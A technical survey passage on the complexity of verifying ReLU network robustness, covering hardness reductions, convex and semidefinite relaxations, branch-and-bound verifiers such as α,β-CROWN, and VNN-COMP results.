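For q = 2, the same argument leads to the largest output over the unit sphere, and no short list of directions is enough. The hardness proofs use the fact that any number of corners can lie on a circle. For example, the points (0, 1), (−0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6) all have l_2 length 1, and together with their negatives they form a hexagon, which is a zonotope generated by half of its edges. Adding more such pairs of points gives a polygon with any number of corners, all at distance 1 from the origin, while every other point of the polygon is closer. Two dimensions can therefore encode a choice among any number of options. For the l_1 norm in the plane, an algorithm has to check only four directions, however many corners the polygon has.

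Das and colleagues use one such polygon for each colour in the clique problem, which takes 2k dimensions. They then add short segments that make the total slightly longer for each pair of chosen vertices joined by an edge, so the longest vector reveals whether the graph has a clique. To pass from l_2 to another q, they use the approximation

(1 + εx)^q + (1 − εx)^q ≈ 2 + q(q − 1)ε²x²

for small ε. Summed over all coordinates, the right side is a constant plus a multiple of the squared l_2 length, so an algorithm for the l_q norm would also solve the l_2 problem. At q = 1 the factor q(q − 1) is zero and the argument breaks down, as it should, since the case q = 1 is tractable.

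Several groups settled this question at about the same time, and an AI pipeline found a separate proof for q = 2. *Convex Networks Remain Hard to Certify* (Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana, 2026) also studies approximation. For any fixed accuracy, fixed-parameter algorithms exist. One algorithm replaces the zonotope with a similar one made from about (d log d)/ε² segments, a number independent of the network's width, and then lists the new zonotope's corners. The running time rises steeply as ε shrinks. Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana proved that this is unavoidable: unless FPT = W[1], no deterministic algorithm achieves a relative error of ε in time f(d) times a polynomial in the instance size and 1/ε.

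### Random noise in the weights

The networks in these hardness proofs have carefully chosen weights, so any small disturbance might make them easy to verify. Noise has a similar effect in linear programming, where the simplex method takes exponential time on certain contrived problems, but adding a little random noise to any problem makes the method fast on average. Smoothed analysis studies this effect by taking the worst starting instance and averaging over the noise.

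*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* shows that exact verification is not guaranteed to become easy when a network's parameters are randomly perturbed. Soltanalian adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every weight and bias, rounds the results to a fixed number of binary digits, and clips them to between −2 and 2. The input box and threshold stay the same.

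The proof starts from a strong form of the hardness of 3-SAT, due to Håstad. It is NP-hard to distinguish formulas in which some assignment satisfies every clause from formulas in which every assignment violates at least a tenth of the clauses. The network has one hidden layer with four ReLUs per clause. As before, a literal has the value x or 1 − x. Each of a clause's three literals, with value q, has a unit

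max(0, q − 1/2), with output weight 2/3.

The fourth unit takes the average L of the clause's three literal values and computes

max(0, L − 1/3), with output weight −1.

If every input is 0 or 1, each true literal adds 1/3 to the output. The fourth unit subtracts the excess when two or three literals are true, so a true clause contributes exactly 1/3 and a false one contributes 0.

Fractional inputs do no better. Suppose an input is a distance δ from the nearer of 0 and 1. Compared with the rounded input, this costs δ/3 at every place where the variable occurs, and the most it can win back is δ/3 at each place in a clause that is false after rounding. The losses always cover the gains, so rounding never lowers the output. If g is the output, m the number of clauses, and unsat the smallest number of clauses that any assignment violates, then

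max g = (m − unsat)/3.

The maximum is m/3 for a satisfiable formula and at most 0.3m in the other case. Soltanalian puts the threshold halfway between them, at 19m/60, which leaves a margin of m/60 on each side. With m = 6,000 clauses, the maximum is 2,000 in the first case and at most 1,800 in the second, so the threshold is 1,900 and the margin is 100.

Noise changes the verifier's answer only if it shifts the maximum by at least this margin. The network has at most 14m + 4 weights and biases, and a small change in any one of them moves the output by at most twice that change. At σ = 2^{−11}, about 0.0005, the worst effects of all the changes add up to at most about 54 on average for 6,000 clauses, well below 100. Both the margin and the total effect of the noise grow in proportion to m, so the noise level need not shrink as the network grows. The noise changes the answer with probability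 at most e^{−m/8}, which is below 0.0004 even for the smallest formulas in the proof, which have 64 clauses.

This argument works only if the gap grows with the network. In the 3-SAT network of Sälzer and Lange, the gap between the two cases can be as small as 1 no matter how many clauses there are, so noise in thousands of weights could hide it. In Soltanalian's numerical illustration, growing the network 128-fold reduced the noise allowed by the proof's bound from about 0.001 to about 0.000008 when the gap stayed fixed, but left it at about 0.001 when the gap grew with the network.

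If NP is not contained in BPP, as most theorists believe, then no exact verifier runs in polynomial time on average over the noise for every starting network. BPP is the class of problems that randomised algorithms solve in polynomial time with a bounded chance of error. If such a verifier existed, a program could decide whether a formula is satisfiable by building the network, adding noise, and running the verifier for up to 100 times its expected running time. The program would give the right answer with a probability above 2/3, which would put every NP problem in BPP.

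With Max-Cut, the incidence-matrix networks also have a gap proportional to their size, so the networks' hardness that comes from the ∞→1 norm remains under a small fixed amount of noise.

The theorem concerns the worst starting network, not a typical trained one, and training may produce networks that are much easier to verify. The theorem also doesn't rule out fast algorithms for networks with few inputs or few units that can switch on or off. The noise level is also small compared with weights of size up to 1.

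Wurm studied a different problem, in which the weights can also vary, as they might after a hardware fault. The problem is to decide whether some input and some choice of weights, each within a small interval, make the network violate its specification. This is ∃ℝ-complete, meaning that it is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. The result holds even if every unit outputs its weighted sum unchanged. Such a network is linear and easy to verify when the weights are fixed, but when they are unknown, the output contains products of unknowns from successive layers.

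### Narrow networks

A network with a single input and one hidden layer of 100 units has at most 101 linear pieces. With the same 100 units arranged in 25 layers of four, it can have up to 5^25 pieces, about 3 × 10^17, because each layer can cut every existing piece into five. Restricting the width therefore does not limit the number of pieces if the depth can grow.

*Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) proves that finding a counterexample is NP-complete for networks of width 4 with a single input between 0 and 1. The networks in the proof evaluate a 3-SAT formula, so the single input must encode the values of all the formula's variables. It can't encode them as binary digits, because reading the first digit requires a function that jumps from 0 to 1 at 1/2, and ReLU networks compute only continuous functions.

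Bournez and colleagues encode a truth assignment as a base-4 fraction, using only the digits 1 (true) and 3 (false). The assignment true, false, true becomes 1/4 + 3/16 + 1/64 = 29/64. A number whose first digit is 1 lies between 1/4 and 1/2, and one whose first digit is 3 lies between 3/4 and 1. In the gap between the two ranges, the network's output can rise gradually from one value to the other. Multiplying by 4 and subtracting the first digit brings the next digit to the front, so a deep network can read the digits one at a time with only a few units per layer.

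Most numbers between 0 and 1 contain digits that valid codes don't use, and the network has to reject those numbers. A subnetwork of width 2, applied n times, outputs zero only near the 2^n valid codes, which form a fractal pattern. One of the four units in each layer carries this error signal to the network's output, while the other three read digits and check clauses.

At width 1, verification takes polynomial time because the network computes a monotonic function with few pieces. The complexity at widths 2 and 3 is still open for arbitrary inputs between 0 and 1. If the specification allows only valid codes as inputs, the problem is NP-complete at width 3.

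### Rounding, smooth activations and repeated use

The results so far assume that a ReLU network runs once, in exact arithmetic. Changing these assumptions changes the complexity. The table gives the complexity of finding a counterexample, or more generally an input that leads to a specified set of outputs.

| Model | Assumptions | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Finite precision | fixed- or floating-point numbers of limited length; specification written in terms of bits | PSPACE-complete |
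| Smooth activations, exact | functions such as tanh, exact real outputs | algorithms known only under unproven hypotheses |
| Smooth activations, with tolerance | width 6; outputs either come within δ of the specified set or all stay more than 2δ away | NP-complete |
| Repeated ReLU network, T steps, T in unary | width 4, exact arithmetic | NP-complete |
| Repeated ReLU network, T steps, T in binary | width 4, exact arithmetic | NEXP-complete |
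| Repeated ReLU network, no limit on steps | width 4, exact arithmetic | undecidable |

Wurm attributes the result for finite precision to Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer. PSPACE is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes both NP and coNP, so limiting the numbers to a finite set does not make verification easier in general.

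Smooth activations such as tanh are difficult because they involve exponentials. Whether an algorithm can always decide if an expression with exponentials reaches a given value exactly depends on open questions in mathematics. *Iterated Narrow Networks* avoids this by allowing a tolerance δ. With this tolerance, verification is NP-complete for all the common smooth activations, including sigmoid, GELU and Swish. The proof replaces each ReLU with a small group of smooth units that closely approximates it, which requires two extra units of width.

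A neural network that controls a machine is used repeatedly. At each step, its output affects the machine's state, which becomes its next input, and a safety property has to hold after every step. *Iterated Narrow Networks* studies the simplest version, in which a fixed network of width 4 receives its own output as its next input.

Such a network can simulate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer with unlimited memory. One number stores the tape to the left of the machine's current position, and another stores the machine's internal state and the tape to the right, again in base 4 with the digits 1 and 3. Moving along the tape multiplies one number by 4 and divides the other by 4. A third number is working space, and a fourth becomes and stays positive once the network reads an invalid digit. Verifying the network then means deciding whether the machine ever reaches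 a certain state.

The complexity depends on how the specification expresses T, the limit on the number of steps the network runs. If T is written in unary, as a row of T strokes, the limit is itself T symbols long, so a polynomial-time algorithm can run the network for T steps. If T is written in binary, 20 digits are enough to specify a million steps, and the problem becomes NEXP-complete. NEXP is the counterpart of NP with exponential instead of polynomial time. NEXP-complete problems provably have no polynomial-time algorithms, whether or not P = NP. If there is no limit on the steps, the problem includes Turing's halting problem, which no algorithm can solve.

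These last two results depend on exact arithmetic. Each move along the tape multiplies an error by 4, so a rounding error of 2^{−53}, typical of double-precision numbers, grows to 1/2 after 26 moves. A computer that stores the state in a fixed number of bits also has only finitely many states, so the halting argument does not apply to it. *Iterated Narrow Networks* suggests that networks that never increase the distance between two states would avoid the two highest levels, but this is not proved.

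### Few unstable neurons

In practice, the difficulty of exact verification depends less on the number of inputs or the width of the network than on how many ReLUs can switch between on and off within the ball. A verifier first computes a lower bound L and an upper bound U on the value z that enters each ReLU. For the first hidden layer these bounds are exact and easy to find, since each input can take whichever end of its range makes z smallest or largest. If L is at least 0, the unit is always on and its output is y = z, and if U is at most 0, it is always off and y = 0. Only units with L < 0 < U are unstable.

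An unstable unit needs one yes/no variable a and four linear conditions:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ Ua, y ≤ z − L(1 − a).

With a = 1 these constraints force y = z, and with a = 0 they force y = 0. Once every a is fixed, the network is linear, and finding the worst-case margin over an l_1 or l_infinity ball takes one linear programme per rival class. There are 2^k ways to fix k unstable units, so exact verification takes at most 2^k linear programmes per rival class. It is therefore fixed-parameter tractable in k, whatever the number of inputs or stable units. The maximum per rival class is 1,024 linear programmes for 10 unstable units, about a million for 20, and about 10^15 for 50.

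The count depends on the image as well as the network. In the triangle network, all six units are unstable around the grey image (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), which gives 64 cases. Around (0.2, 0.5, 0.8) with ε = 0.1, the pixels cannot change order, so no unit can switch and a single linear programme is enough. In deeper layers the bounds L and U are usually not exact, so a verifier may treat a stable unit as unstable. This adds cases to check but does not make the answer wrong.

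Many of the 2^k cases may also be impossible. In a network with one hidden layer, only the boundaries of the unstable units cross the ball, so with d inputs they cut it into at most about k^d pieces, each corresponding to one case. With 50 unstable units and three inputs, at most 20,876 of the roughly 10^15 cases can occur. With 784 inputs, all of the cases can occur, and a verifier has to rule out many at once.

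## What can a polynomial-time verifier guarantee?

Unless P = NP, a polynomial-time verifier must leave some robust networks uncertified. It can still guarantee to certify, for example, every network whose margin is more than 1.78 times the most that an allowed perturbation could reduce it. For networks that compute ||A(x − x_0)||_1, a semidefinite relaxation achieves that factor on l_infinity balls, and no polynomial-time verifier can achieve 1.77 unless P = NP. For networks with output weights of both signs, no factor is achievable. These are worst-case limits, and on some trained networks, bounds that are much faster to compute come within a few percentage points of the exact value.

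### Three bounds for the triangle network

In the triangle network, six ReLUs compute the positive and negative parts of the differences between three pixels, and the rival's score is the sum of their outputs. The correct class has the constant score b. If every pixel of the image is 0.5 and ε = 0.1, the worst-case drop is 0.4, which is the most the margin can fall within the ball.

Interval arithmetic computes a lower and an upper limit for every value in the network. Each pixel lies between 0.4 and 0.6, so each difference lies between −0.2 and 0.2, and each ReLU's output lies between 0 and 0.2. Adding the six upper limits gives 1.2. This takes about as much computation as running the network twice, but it ignores dependencies between the values. The units max(0, x_1 − x_2) and max(0, x_2 − x_1) cannot both be positive, yet the bound of 1.2 includes 0.2 for each.

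The triangle relaxation, which Rüdiger Ehlers proposed in 2017, keeps part of that dependence. (The name refers to its shape and has nothing to do with the triangle graph.) If the input z of a ReLU lies between L < 0 and U > 0, the output y satisfies

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and y ≤ U(z − L)/(U − L).

These inequalities describe a triangle in the plane of z and y, the smallest convex set that contains the ReLU's graph between L and U. Replacing every unstable ReLU with its triangle turns verification into a linear programme. In the example, L = −0.2 and U = 0.2, so the upper limit on y is (z + 0.2)/2. For the opposite unit, whose input is −z, it is (−z + 0.2)/2. The two limits sum to 0.2 for every z, so the three pairs total at most 0.6. The linear programme reaches this value at the original image, where every unit's true output is zero but the relaxation allows 0.1.

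The semidefinite relaxation that Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang introduced for ReLU networks in 2018 starts from an exact description: y = max(0, z) exactly when

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and y² = yz.

It then replaces every quantity with a vector and every product with an inner product. A fixed unit vector e stands for the number 1, so the ordinary value of a quantity is the inner product of its vector with e. Each pixel's deviation from 0.5 becomes a vector d_i of length at most 0.1, and the difference between pixels i and j becomes z = d_i − d_j. The equation y·y = y·z places y on the sphere whose diameter runs from 0 to z. The largest ordinary value on that sphere is (z·e + |z|)/2, where |z| is the length of z. For the opposite unit it is (−z·e + |z|)/2, so the two units together contribute at most |z|, the distance between d_i and d_j. As in the relaxation of the norm, the total of the three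 distances is largest when the vectors point 120° apart, which gives 0.1 × 3√3, about 0.52.

| Method | Bound on the drop at ε = 0.1 | Margins it certifies | Radii it certifies if b = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | 1.2 | b > 1.2 | ε < 0.042 |
| Triangle relaxation | 0.6 | b > 0.6 | ε < 0.083 |
| Semidefinite relaxation | about 0.52 | b > 0.52 | ε < 0.096 |
| Exact verification | 0.4 | b > 0.4 | ε < 0.125 |

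At b = 0.5 and ε = 0.1 the network is robust, but all three relaxations fail to certify it. At b = 0.55 only the semidefinite relaxation certifies it.

The same calculations work for any matrix A. Let S be the sum of the absolute values of its entries. For the network that computes ||A(x − x_0)||_1, interval arithmetic gives the bound 2εS, the triangle relaxation gives εS, and the semidefinite relaxation gives ε·SDP(A), where SDP(A) is the relaxation of the ∞→1 norm in Grothendieck's inequality.

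The triangle bound is exact if reversing the signs of some rows and columns makes A non-negative, because the norm is then S. Otherwise it can be much too large, since S does not depend on the signs. For example, an n × n Hadamard matrix, whose entries are 1 and −1 and whose rows are perpendicular, has S equal to n² but an ∞→1 norm of at most n^{1.5}. For n = 1,024, the triangle bound is therefore at least 32 times the norm. The semidefinite bound is at most 1.78 times the norm for any matrix.

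### The best possible factor

A verifier is sound if it never certifies a network that is not robust. Suppose a sound polynomial-time verifier certified every network of this kind whose margin b was more than 1.7 times its true worst-case drop. We could then use it to distinguish matrices whose ∞→1 norm is below 100 from matrices whose norm is at least 170. Given a matrix A, we build the network for A with ε = 1 and b = 170. If the norm is below 100, the drop is also below 100, so b is more than 1.7 times the drop and the verifier must certify the network. If the norm is at least 170, some input in the ball brings the margin to zero or below, so a sound verifier cannot certify the network.

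A single run would therefore separate the two kinds of matrix. By the Unique Games theorem, this task is NP-hard, after suitable scaling, for every fixed ratio below K_G, so no polynomial-time algorithm can achieve even a factor of 1.77 unless P = NP. Aaronson describes the same consequence for a range of optimisation problems, in which doing slightly better than a semidefinite relaxation is NP-hard.

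*What the Machine Invented* (2026), an analysis of OpenAI's October results, reports that the Lean proof of the Unique Games theorem fills 475 files and proves several of the older theorems it relies on from scratch. These include a version of the PCP theorem, the basis of most hardness-of-approximation results. The π/2 result of Briët, Regev and Saket sets a slightly weaker limit on verifiers without relying on the Unique Games theorem, ruling out a guaranteed factor of 1.57 unless P = NP.

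The semidefinite relaxation matches the limit. Its bound is at most K_G times the true drop, so it certifies every network of this kind whose margin is more than K_G times the drop. If a network is robust up to distance r, the relaxation proves robustness up to at least 56 percent of r, and no polynomial-time method can always reach 57 percent unless P = NP. For l_2 balls, the relaxation limits the sum of the squared lengths of the input vectors instead of each length. The factor is then √(π/2), about 1.253, which is again the best possible, and the certified radius is at least 79 percent of the true one.

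Restricting the matrices can change the factor. A verifier that recognised a network built from a graph's incidence matrix could use the Goemans–Williamson relaxation of Max-Cut, whose factor of about 1.138 is the best possible in polynomial time for these networks if the Unique Games Conjecture is true and P ≠ NP. For the triangle, this relaxation bounds the drop by 0.45 instead of 0.52.

### When terms can cancel

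These guarantees hold only for networks that add up absolute values. The earlier network, which sums max(0, x_i) − ½ max(0, 2x_i) over n inputs between −1 and 1, always outputs 0. Interval arithmetic bounds its output by n, and the triangle and semidefinite relaxations both bound it by n/2, so none of these bounds is within any factor of the true value.

A program could easily detect this particular cancellation, but no polynomial-time program can detect them all unless P = NP. This follows from the bias-free network of spikes by Froese and colleagues, with its output as the rival's score and a small enough constant as the correct class's score. The ball then contains an adversarial example if the underlying graph has a clique with one vertex of each colour, and otherwise the worst-case drop is 0.

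Suppose that a sound verifier certifies every network whose margin is more than c times its drop. If there is no clique, the network's drop is 0, so its positive margin exceeds c times the drop and the verifier must certify it. If there is a clique, the verifier cannot certify the network. The verifier would therefore solve the clique problem, however large c is. Unless P = NP, this means that every sound polynomial-time verifier fails to certify some networks whose margin stays at or above its starting value throughout the ball.

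Allowing a fixed additive error does not help either, because in Soltanalian's 3-SAT networks the gap between satisfiable and hard unsatisfiable formulas grows with the number of clauses. With 6,000 clauses, a constant score of 2,000 for the correct class, and every input starting at 1/2, the margin at the original input is 3,000. It falls to 0 somewhere in the ball if the formula is satisfiable, and stays at 200 or more if the formula is one of the hard unsatisfiable ones. A verifier that certified every network with a worst-case margin of at least 200 would again solve an NP-hard problem.

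### Relaxing one neuron at a time

Most fast verifiers use linear bounds because semidefinite programmes grow quickly with network size. For a network with 784 inputs and 1,000 ReLUs, the programme's unknown is a symmetric matrix with about 1.6 million distinct entries.

Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, showed that the linear methods of the time shared a limit, which they called the convex relaxation barrier. Some of these methods, such as Fast-Lin and DeepZ, enclose each ReLU between two parallel lines. CROWN and DeepPoly can choose the slope of the lower line separately. Others, such as Wong and Kolter's, work with the dual of the linear programme. All of them relax each ReLU separately, as a function of the single number z, and the triangle is the tightest convex relaxation of that function. Some of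 the dual methods start from the original problem before any relaxation, but Salman and colleagues proved that the best bound these can reach is still the triangle relaxation's. For the triangle network, no method of this family certifies a margin of 0.6 or less.

A year later, Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues, in *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited*, got past the barrier while still relaxing one neuron at a time. They relaxed each ReLU as a function of all its inputs instead of their weighted sum. Consider max(0, x_1 − x_2) with both inputs between 0 and 1. The triangle relaxation gives y ≤ (x_1 − x_2 + 1)/2, while the new one gives the two stronger limits

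y ≤ x_1 and y ≤ 1 − x_2.

The difference matters for the network x_2 + max(0, x_1 − x_2), which computes the larger of its two inputs. At x_1 = x_2 = 1, the triangle relaxation allows an output of 1.5. The second new limit reduces this to 1, the exact value.

A ReLU with 20 inputs can need more than 1.8 million such inequalities. However, given a candidate solution, an algorithm can find the most violated inequality in linear time. A solver can therefore add inequalities only as needed, and the whole relaxation takes polynomial time to solve. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues also built a faster version that avoids linear programming by passing bounds through the network layer by layer. In their tests, it verified more images than the best possible method based on triangles.

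Their relaxation does not improve the bound for the triangle network. At the images (0.6, 0.4, 0.5) and (0.4, 0.6, 0.5), the unit max(0, x_1 − x_2) outputs 0.2 and 0. The two images average to the original image, and the two outputs average to 0.1. Any convex set that contains both input-output pairs also contains their average, so it must allow an output of 0.1 at the original image. The same is true of the other five units, and the bound remains 0.6.

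Multi-neuron relaxations consider several ReLUs jointly. For the triangle network, jointly relaxing the units for any two edges still gives a bound of 0.6, because one split of the vertices cuts both edges, and the image for that split and its mirror image again average to the original. Jointly relaxing all six units gives the exact value, 0.4. More generally, if every odd cycle in a graph has more than k edges, any k of its edges can all be cut by one split, so relaxing the units of k edges at a time still gives a bound of 2ε times the number of edges. For some of these graphs, no split cuts much more than half the edges, so the bound is almost twice the true drop.

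### Functions that a relaxation can bound exactly

A relaxation may be exact for one network and inaccurate for another that computes the same function. Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023) asked which piecewise-linear functions can be computed by a network for which a given relaxation finds the exact range on every box of inputs, in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*.

For functions of one variable, interval arithmetic can be exact if the function only rises or only falls. A ramp that rises from 0 to β between x_0 and x_1, for example, is

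β − max(0, β − β/(x_1 − x_0) · max(0, x − x_0)).

Interval arithmetic loses no information about dependence between terms here, because x appears only once. The inner ReLU clips values below 0, and the outer one clips values above β. Mirman and colleagues showed that no network makes interval arithmetic exact for |x|. The triangle relaxation and DeepPoly can be exact for every convex function of one variable, including |x|, and a multi-neuron relaxation can be exact for every piecewise-linear function of one variable.

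With two variables, the triangle relaxation already fails on max(x_1, x_2). Baader and colleagues proved that no ReLU network for this function, however large, makes the triangle relaxation exact on every box. Yet the function never falls when an input rises, so its maximum on a box is simply its value at the upper corner. The case is easy for a program that knows this and impossible for one that relaxes each ReLU separately. (They count relaxations over several inputs, like that of Tjandraatmadja and colleagues, as multi-neuron.)

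Baader and colleagues recount a 2020 theorem that, for any continuous function on a bounded region and any tolerance, some ReLU network has interval bounds within that tolerance of the function's true range. But the theorem does not provide a fast way to build the network. If a program could convert any given network into such a form in polynomial time, interval arithmetic could then verify it in polynomial time, which is impossible in general unless P = NP.

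### Relaxing whole layers

*Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) studies the strongest convex relaxation that treats one layer at a time. For each layer, this relaxation uses the smallest convex set that contains every true combination of the layer's inputs and outputs. It is exact for a network with one hidden layer, because a linear output has the same maximum over a set as over the smallest convex set around it. But the convex set can be hard to compute, because finding it for the triangle network's counterpart on a large graph would solve Max-Cut.

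With two hidden layers, even this relaxation can fail. Mao and colleagues give an example with two inputs between −1 and 1. The first hidden layer computes

u_1 = max(0, −x_1 − 1.5x_2 − 0.5) and u_2 = max(0, −x_1 + 1.5x_2 − 0.5),

and the rest of the network computes |u_1 − 1| + |u_2 − 1|. If u_1 and u_2 are both positive, their sum is at most 1. If one of them is zero, the other can be as large as 2. The output is therefore never below 1. But the points (2, 0) and (0, 2) are both possible, so any convex set that contains all the possible points also contains (1, 1), where the output would be 0. If the margin is this output minus 0.5, the worst case is 0.5 and the network is robust, but no relaxation that works layer by layer can certify it.

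Mao and colleagues proved that both the absolute and the relative error can be arbitrarily large. Relaxing several layers together removes the problem only if the relaxation covers the whole network. If it covers any fixed fraction of the layers below 100 percent, they insert enough layers that copy their inputs between the two halves of the example that no group of layers relaxed together spans both halves, and the error returns. They checked all their theorems in Lean, and none of the theorems depends on P ≠ NP. They show that no relaxation of this type is a complete verifier, however much computation it uses.

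A different network for the same function can avoid the error. Suppose the output has true minimum m and maximum M on the ball. Adding layers that clip the output to the range from m to M leaves the function unchanged on the ball and makes the layer-by-layer relaxation exact. Every piecewise-linear function therefore has a network that this relaxation bounds exactly, which is not true of the triangle relaxation. The construction is no use for verification, because building the clipping layers requires already knowing m and M.

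### Gaps on trained networks

All these results show that bad networks exist, but how much a relaxation loses on a particular trained network has to be measured. In 2019 Salman and colleagues measured this loss for the triangle relaxation in its strongest form. Earlier programs had used quick approximations for the limits L and U in deeper layers. Salman and colleagues instead solved linear programmes for both limits of every hidden neuron, and then one more for each rival class. The experiments took more than 22 CPU-years on a cluster of 1,000 machines.

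The table shows some of their results for MNIST classifiers with two hidden layers of 100 units, under l_infinity perturbations. Robust error is the share of test images that the network misclassifies under some allowed perturbation. A projected gradient attack gives a lower bound on it, and a verifier gives an upper bound. The exact verifier had an hour for each problem, and where it ran out of time, its result is a range.

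| Training method | ε | Error without attack | Error under attack | Exact verifier | Best triangle bound | Quick linear bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 2.05% | 20.37% | 20.43–48.67% | 65.70% | 75.85% |
| Adversarial | 0.03 | 1.53% | 4.17% | 4.18–5.78% | 10.04% | 13.40% |
| Adversarial | 0.1 | 3.33% | 15.86% | 16.25–34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| Against a linear bound | 0.1 | 4.09% | 13.39% | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |

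For the adversarially trained network at ε = 0.1, accuracy under attack was about 84 percent, but the best triangle bound certified 38 percent of the images. The extra computation closed about 10 points of a 55-point gap. The exact verifier's range implies that weak attacks account for at most about 19 points of the remaining gap, so the relaxation caused most of it.

The network in the last row has the same architecture, but it was trained to minimise a linear upper bound on the worst-case loss. Its accuracy under attack was about 87 percent, and the triangle bound certified 83 percent. The exact verifier finished on this network, so the true robust error is known to be 14.45 percent. The relaxation overestimated this error by less than 3 points, and even the quick bound was within 4 points. At ε = 0.1 this network was slightly more resistant to the attack than the adversarially trained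 one, but its error on unperturbed images was slightly higher.

Salman and colleagues also compared the smallest adversarial perturbation that the attack found with the radius that the linear methods could certify, using ten images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10. On MNIST, the perturbation was between 1.5 and 5 times the radius for networks with ordinary or adversarial training, and less than 1.5 times the radius for networks trained against a linear bound. On CIFAR-10, it was between 1.5 and 2 times the radius for all the networks. The true loss may be smaller than these ratios suggest, since a better attack might have found a closer adversarial example.

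## How far do exact verifiers get in practice?

In 2026, the winner of the annual verification competition, α,β-CROWN, correctly settled 94 percent of the problems in the main track. The networks ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million, and most time limits were between 20 seconds and 20 minutes per problem. Size was a poor guide to difficulty, since the program proved every property of the largest network, while more than a third of its failures came from two transformers with fewer than 80,000 parameters each.

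### Mixed-integer programming

In the mixed-integer programme for a ReLU network, each unstable neuron has the variable a introduced earlier, which is 1 if the neuron is on and 0 if it is off. A general-purpose solver then looks for the worst-case margin.

A solver can prove that the earlier network for the larger of two inputs, x_2 + max(0, x_1 − x_2), never outputs more than 1.2 when both inputs are between 0 and 1. It first lets a take any value from 0 to 1 instead of only 0 or 1, which gives the triangle relaxation, as Tjeng and colleagues note. The relaxed maximum is 1.5, at x_1 = x_2 = 1 and a = 1/2, so this step does not yet prove the property. The solver then branches on a. With a = 0 the ReLU outputs 0 and the network outputs x_2, which is at most 1. With a = 1 the ReLU outputs x_1 − x_2 and the network outputs x_1, which is also at most 1. Both maxima are below 1.2, so the proof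 is complete after three linear programmes.

In a larger network, the relaxed solution usually leaves many of these variables at fractional values. The solver picks one, creates a subproblem for each of its two values, and repeats the process. It discards a subproblem when the bound proves the property there or when no input satisfies its constraints. It stops early if it finds an input that violates the property.

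Exact verifiers do much of their work before the search, when they bound the input of every ReLU. Tjeng and colleagues start with interval arithmetic and solve linear programmes only for unstable neurons, those that the interval bounds still allow to switch on or off. They stop as soon as one bound shows that the neuron cannot switch. On one MNIST classifier, bounding took an average of 3.4 seconds per image this way, instead of the 7.7 seconds it took with linear programmes from the start, and the search that followed was just as short.

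### Branch and bound with fast bounds

Solving a linear programme for every subproblem is slow when the network is large. α,β-CROWN uses bounds that take less computation, and a GPU can compute them for thousands of subproblems at once. It encloses each unstable ReLU between two lines. It then works backwards from the output, replacing each layer with its linear bounds, until it has a linear function of the input that never exceeds the margin. The smallest value of that function over the ball follows from the dual norm of its coefficients. The lower line of each ReLU can have any slope between 0 and 1, and α,β-CROWN adjusts these slopes, called α, by gradient ascent to tighten the bound.

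If the bound is still too weak, the program splits an unstable neuron into an "on" case and an "off" case. *Closing the Loop* (2026) points out that this may not help by itself, because simple bound propagation ignores the condition that defines each case. For example, the network x − 2 max(0, x) equals −|x|, so its maximum on the interval from −1 to 1 is 0. In the "on" case, where x ≥ 0, the network reduces to −x. Simple bound propagation still lets x range over the whole interval, so it gives a bound of 1, reached at x = −1, which is outside that case.

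Shiqi Wang and colleagues solved this problem in 2021 with multipliers called β. Since x ≥ 0 in the "on" case, adding βx with β ≥ 0 never lowers the function there. The maximum of −x + βx over the whole interval is therefore still an upper bound for that case, and with β = 1 it is 0, the exact value. Their program optimises α and β together, without solving any linear programmes.

In the triangle network with ε = 0.1 and b = 0.5, the triangle relaxation gives an upper bound of 0.6 on the rival's score, so the verifier has to split, and the search tree grows.

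| Level | Subproblems | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | bound 0.6, split on x_1 against x_2 |
| After one split | 2 | bound 0.6 in both, split on x_2 against x_3 |
| After two splits | 4 | bound 0.4 in two, 0.6 in the other two |
| After three splits | 4 | bound 0.4 in all |

The first split doesn't help, because the relaxation of the other two edges is as loose as before. After the second split, the verifier can discard the two cases in which the splits already determine the order of all three pixels. The proof ends with six cases, one for each ordering.

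Without such pruning, every level doubles the number of subproblems. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) describes recomputing the bounds after each split as the way to slow this growth. A program that bounds 100,000 subproblems per second can complete about 23 full levels in 100 seconds, and hardware ten times faster would add only three more.

### From days to seconds

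The longest-running benchmark is ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each has five inputs and 300 ReLUs in six layers. When Katz and colleagues introduced *Reluplex* in 2017, verifying a property of one of these networks took from seconds to days, and some runs never finished, according to Ladner and colleagues. In 2026, three programs settled all 186 problems within the limit of 116 seconds each, and α,β-CROWN needed about two seconds for many of the proofs. The newer programs also ran on much faster hardware.

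Tjeng and colleagues' mixed-integer verifier was 100 to 1,000 times faster than Reluplex at finding the smallest adversarial perturbation. It also handled convolutional networks with more than 100,000 ReLUs, because most of those ReLUs could not switch between active and inactive under any allowed perturbation. GPU-based branch-and-bound verifiers later became the leading approach, and one of them, α,β-CROWN, has won every annual neural network verification competition (VNN-COMP) since 2021.

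The table compares its 2026 main-track results with the 2025 results reported in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025).

| α,β-CROWN, main track | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | 16 | 24 |
| Problems | 2,699 | 3,373 |
| Property proved | 1,493 (55%) | 1,982 (59%) |
| Counterexample found | 1,082 (40%) | 1,182 (35%) |
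| No answer | 124 (5%) | 208 (6%) |
| Wrong answer | 0 | 1 |

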